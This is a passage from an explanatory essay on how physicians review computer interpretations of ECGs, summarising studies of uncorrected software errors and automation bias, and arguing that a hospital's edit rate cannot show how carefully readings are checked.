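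### When the software is wrong

The clearest records of uncorrected errors concern atrial fibrillation. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-read 2,298 ECGs, taken from 1,085 patients, that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients.

For 92 of the 382 patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistaken label, and this changed the patient's care. Thirty-nine patients received unsuitable treatment, including blood thinners and drugs to control the heart rhythm, both of which can cause serious harm. Ninety had unnecessary tests. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation, which could be copied into their later medical records.

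*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in Swedish primary care. It covers all computer readings of these two related rhythms in one region. Of the 988 patients whom the software had labelled with either rhythm, 89 had neither. Primary care physicians left 36 of those 89 labels uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners as a result. The software was wrong less often than in the American study, but physicians missed 40% of its errors. The numbers are small, and the findings depend on what physicians had written in the records.

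Both studies began with tracings that software had labelled abnormal, so neither can show how often physicians overlook arrhythmias that the software missed. They also mainly concern the treating physician. Kashou and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Anh, Krishnan and Bogun as part of the evidence that a computer's errors can end up in a cardiologist's final report. *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that over-readers accept a wrong machine reading more often than first readers do, possibly because over-readers cannot see the patient and may lack the clinical history.

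If that is right, it poses a problem for the payment rules. A cardiologist reading tracings from patients she has not seen may know more about ECGs than the treating physician and still be more easily misled by a wrong machine reading. The treating physician can check the patient's pulse and ask about palpitations. A cardiologist whose software shows earlier ECGs and current medications, as at the Maine hospitals, has some information about the patient, but only if she takes the time to look at it.

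### Experiments with wrong machine readings

Researchers cannot tell from hospital records what a physician would have decided without the printout, so they have also deliberately shown physicians wrong readings. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) heard a short case history and then read an ECG. Some saw it with a false machine reading of acute ischaemia, and others saw the same tracing with no machine reading.

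The false reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the ECG, but those who saw it were more likely to recommend a procedure to reopen a blocked artery (30%, against 10% of the others). Even among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the false reading and 25% without it. Seeing it may have made them more confident in their own diagnosis.

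The experiment used a single ECG, which residents read in a teaching session, not while treating a patient. Still, the result is a reason for caution about judging a review by the report alone. The two groups wrote similar interpretations, so anyone comparing their reports would have concluded that the printout had no influence.

Other experiments found that wrong machine readings also change physicians' interpretations. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 100 ECGs to 30 fellows, doctors training in a medical subspecialty, half of them in cardiology. A machine diagnosis influenced the fellows most when it was the only one shown, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suggested that showing several possible diagnoses would probably make readers more accurate. ECG machines often print a single rhythm diagnosis, the format that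 influenced the fellows most.

*Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) found a much stronger association. In the study, 196 physicians read smartwatch recordings that carried an automated diagnosis. When that diagnosis was wrong, the odds that a physician would misread atrial fibrillation were about 32 times higher. At those odds, physicians who would otherwise misread 10% of the recordings would misread 78%. Neither years of experience nor confidence protected physicians, but those who often saw smartwatch recordings had roughly half the odds of a mistake. Some of the association may be due to difficult recordings that confuse both software and people. A watch also records only one lead, which gives a physician much less to check than a 12-lead ECG.

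Wrong machine suggestions can mislead experts too, at least in other fields. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 45.5% when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. A cardiologist whose worklist begins with a long run of correct normal readings could be misled in a similar way.

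### When the machine reading helps

Machine readings can also make physicians more accurate. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each. The ECGs came in 40 matched pairs with similar findings, one with a machine reading and one without, so no cardiologist had to read the same tracing twice. With machine readings, the cardiologists took 28% less time on average and agreed better with an expert standard, without reporting more findings that were absent. The readings helped most on ECGs with many clear-cut diagnoses.

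Medicare pays a flat fee per reading, so a cardiologist who spent 28% less time on each ECG would earn about 39% more per hour of reading. According to this experiment, her readings would also be better, which weakens the suspicion that fast readers must be careless.

The cardiologists in Brailer's experiment knew they were being timed, and they may have checked the machine's statements more closely than they would at the end of a long list of ECGs. The main results also average over all the tracings, so they do not show how the cardiologists did on the ones the software misread. Since the software is right about most ECGs, physicians can benefit from it overall and still do worse on the ones it gets wrong.

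Less expert readers seem to gain more. GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* describes a later study by Kashou in which computer readings improved accuracy by 19.9% among medical students, 16.1% among nurses and 10% among fellows. GE sells such software, so it has an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible. Family practice residents did poorly when reading ECGs without computer help. *Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Reading by Family Practice Residents* (Sur, Kaye and colleagues, 2000) reports that 21% of 61 residents missed an acute heart attack, and that third-year residents scored no better than beginners.

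Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1987) argued in *Computerized Electrocardiogram Interpretations* that a machine reading would make family doctors more careful by serving as a second opinion. It would suggest findings they had not considered and force them to review their own interpretation. This works only if the physician interprets the ECG before seeing the machine's reading, which is not the usual order in a hospital ECG system.

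Counting disagreements doesn't show whether a second reader improves on the first. In 1992 Woolley, Henck and Luck compared the readings of family physicians, a computer and a cardiology service, but when such readers differ, somebody has to decide who was right, and it is not always the specialist. A 1996 study by Todd, Hoffman and Morgan, summarised by Sur and colleagues, compared emergency physicians' readings of 1,000 ECGs with those of the cardiologists who checked them. The two differed significantly on 190. A panel of expert cardiologists, who did not know which reading was whose, preferred the checking cardiologist's on 118 and the emergency physician's on 72. Automatically replacing the first reading with the second would therefore have made the report worse in 38% of the disagreements, in the panel's judgement.

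### Why an edit rate cannot show care

The share of reports that physicians change depends on how often the software is wrong and on how many of its errors they catch. Suppose a physician changes only wrong readings and always corrects them properly. The edit rate is then the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so very different hospitals can have the same one. In this invented example, each hospital records 1,000 ECGs:

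| | Good software, careful reader | Poor software, inattentive reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine readings | 100 | 300 |
| Share of errors the reader catches | 90% | 30% |
| Reports the reader changes | 90 | 90 |
| Errors left in signed reports | 10 | 210 |
| Unchanged reports that are wrong | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 210 of 910 (23.1%) |

Both hospitals have an edit rate of 9%, but the second leaves 21 times as many errors in its patients' records. The assumed error rates are realistic. Shah and Rubin found the wrong rhythm in 12% of machine readings, and Kraik and colleagues found an error of some kind in 39%.

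A high edit rate does not prove care either. Suppose the inattentive reader also rewords 210 of the 700 correct reports because he dislikes the machine's phrasing. He then changes 300 reports in 1,000 but still leaves 210 errors uncorrected. A count of every textual difference, like the one at Cedars-Sinai, would give him the same edit rate as a reader who corrected all 300 errors and changed nothing else.

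Leaving rewording aside, the rate of 18.4% at Cedars-Sinai in 2023 could mean that the software was wrong on 20% of ECGs and physicians caught 92% of the errors, or that it was wrong on 37% and they caught half. The fall from 42.2% could therefore be good or bad for patients.

A hospital can separate the two cases by having an expert re-read a random sample of the unchanged reports from the tracing alone. In a sample of 100, the expert would expect to find about one error at the first hospital and 23 at the second. If 23% of the second hospital's 910 unchanged reports are wrong, its reader missed about 210 errors and corrected 90, which is 30% of the total. At Medicare's fee, 100 re-readings would cost $835, though Medicare would regard them as quality control and leave the hospital to pay.

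The expert's judgement adds some noise. The Mayo specialists differed almost fourfold over how many signed reports needed major edits, so a hospital can't conclude much from a difference between 3% and 10%. But the difference between 1% and 23% is too large to be explained by one expert's judgement.

The hospital also has to do this with its own tracings, because it can't safely rely on an error rate from elsewhere. A Japanese task force reported in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021) that there was no reliable large-scale figure for how often automated diagnoses were wrong. Published rates varied with the type of institution.

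The Mayo study comes close to this measurement because specialists judged the same ECGs before and after a cardiologist signed them. The share needing major edits fell from 13.5% to 6.0%, or about one report in 17, so the cardiologists' review removed a net 56% of the serious errors. The cardiologists may have caught more than that, since some errors in the signed reports could have been their own rather than the machine's.

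### Paid and unpaid, required and voluntary

None of these studies compares physicians who earned a fee for reading with physicians who did not, or a required review with a voluntary one. Chiu and colleagues left out every report that no physician had reviewed, so their data cannot show what happens without a review. The Mayo researchers chose ECGs that already had a cardiologist's report. In the experiments, physicians read tracings that the researchers had selected, and no patient's bill depended on the answer. The atrial fibrillation studies compare physicians' readings with the software's.

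Sur and colleagues come closest to addressing payment. They noted in 2000 that many primary care physicians used to have a cardiologist verify their office ECGs, but that payment for this was by then "rarely available". They concluded that family doctors had to become better at reading ECGs. They did not test whether patients had been safer when cardiologists checked the ECGs.

Researchers could use existing signed reports to study whether payment affects how carefully physicians check machine readings. Veterans' hospitals generally can't bill Medicare for a reading, while most other American hospitals can, and many in both groups probably use the same ECG software. Researchers could match reports from the two groups by software version and type of patient, then have experts re-read a sample of those that physicians left unchanged. If physicians at the veterans' hospitals had missed many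 more errors, that would be evidence that the fee leads physicians to check readings more carefully as well as sign them, although the two kinds of hospital differ in other ways, such as how many cardiologists they have.
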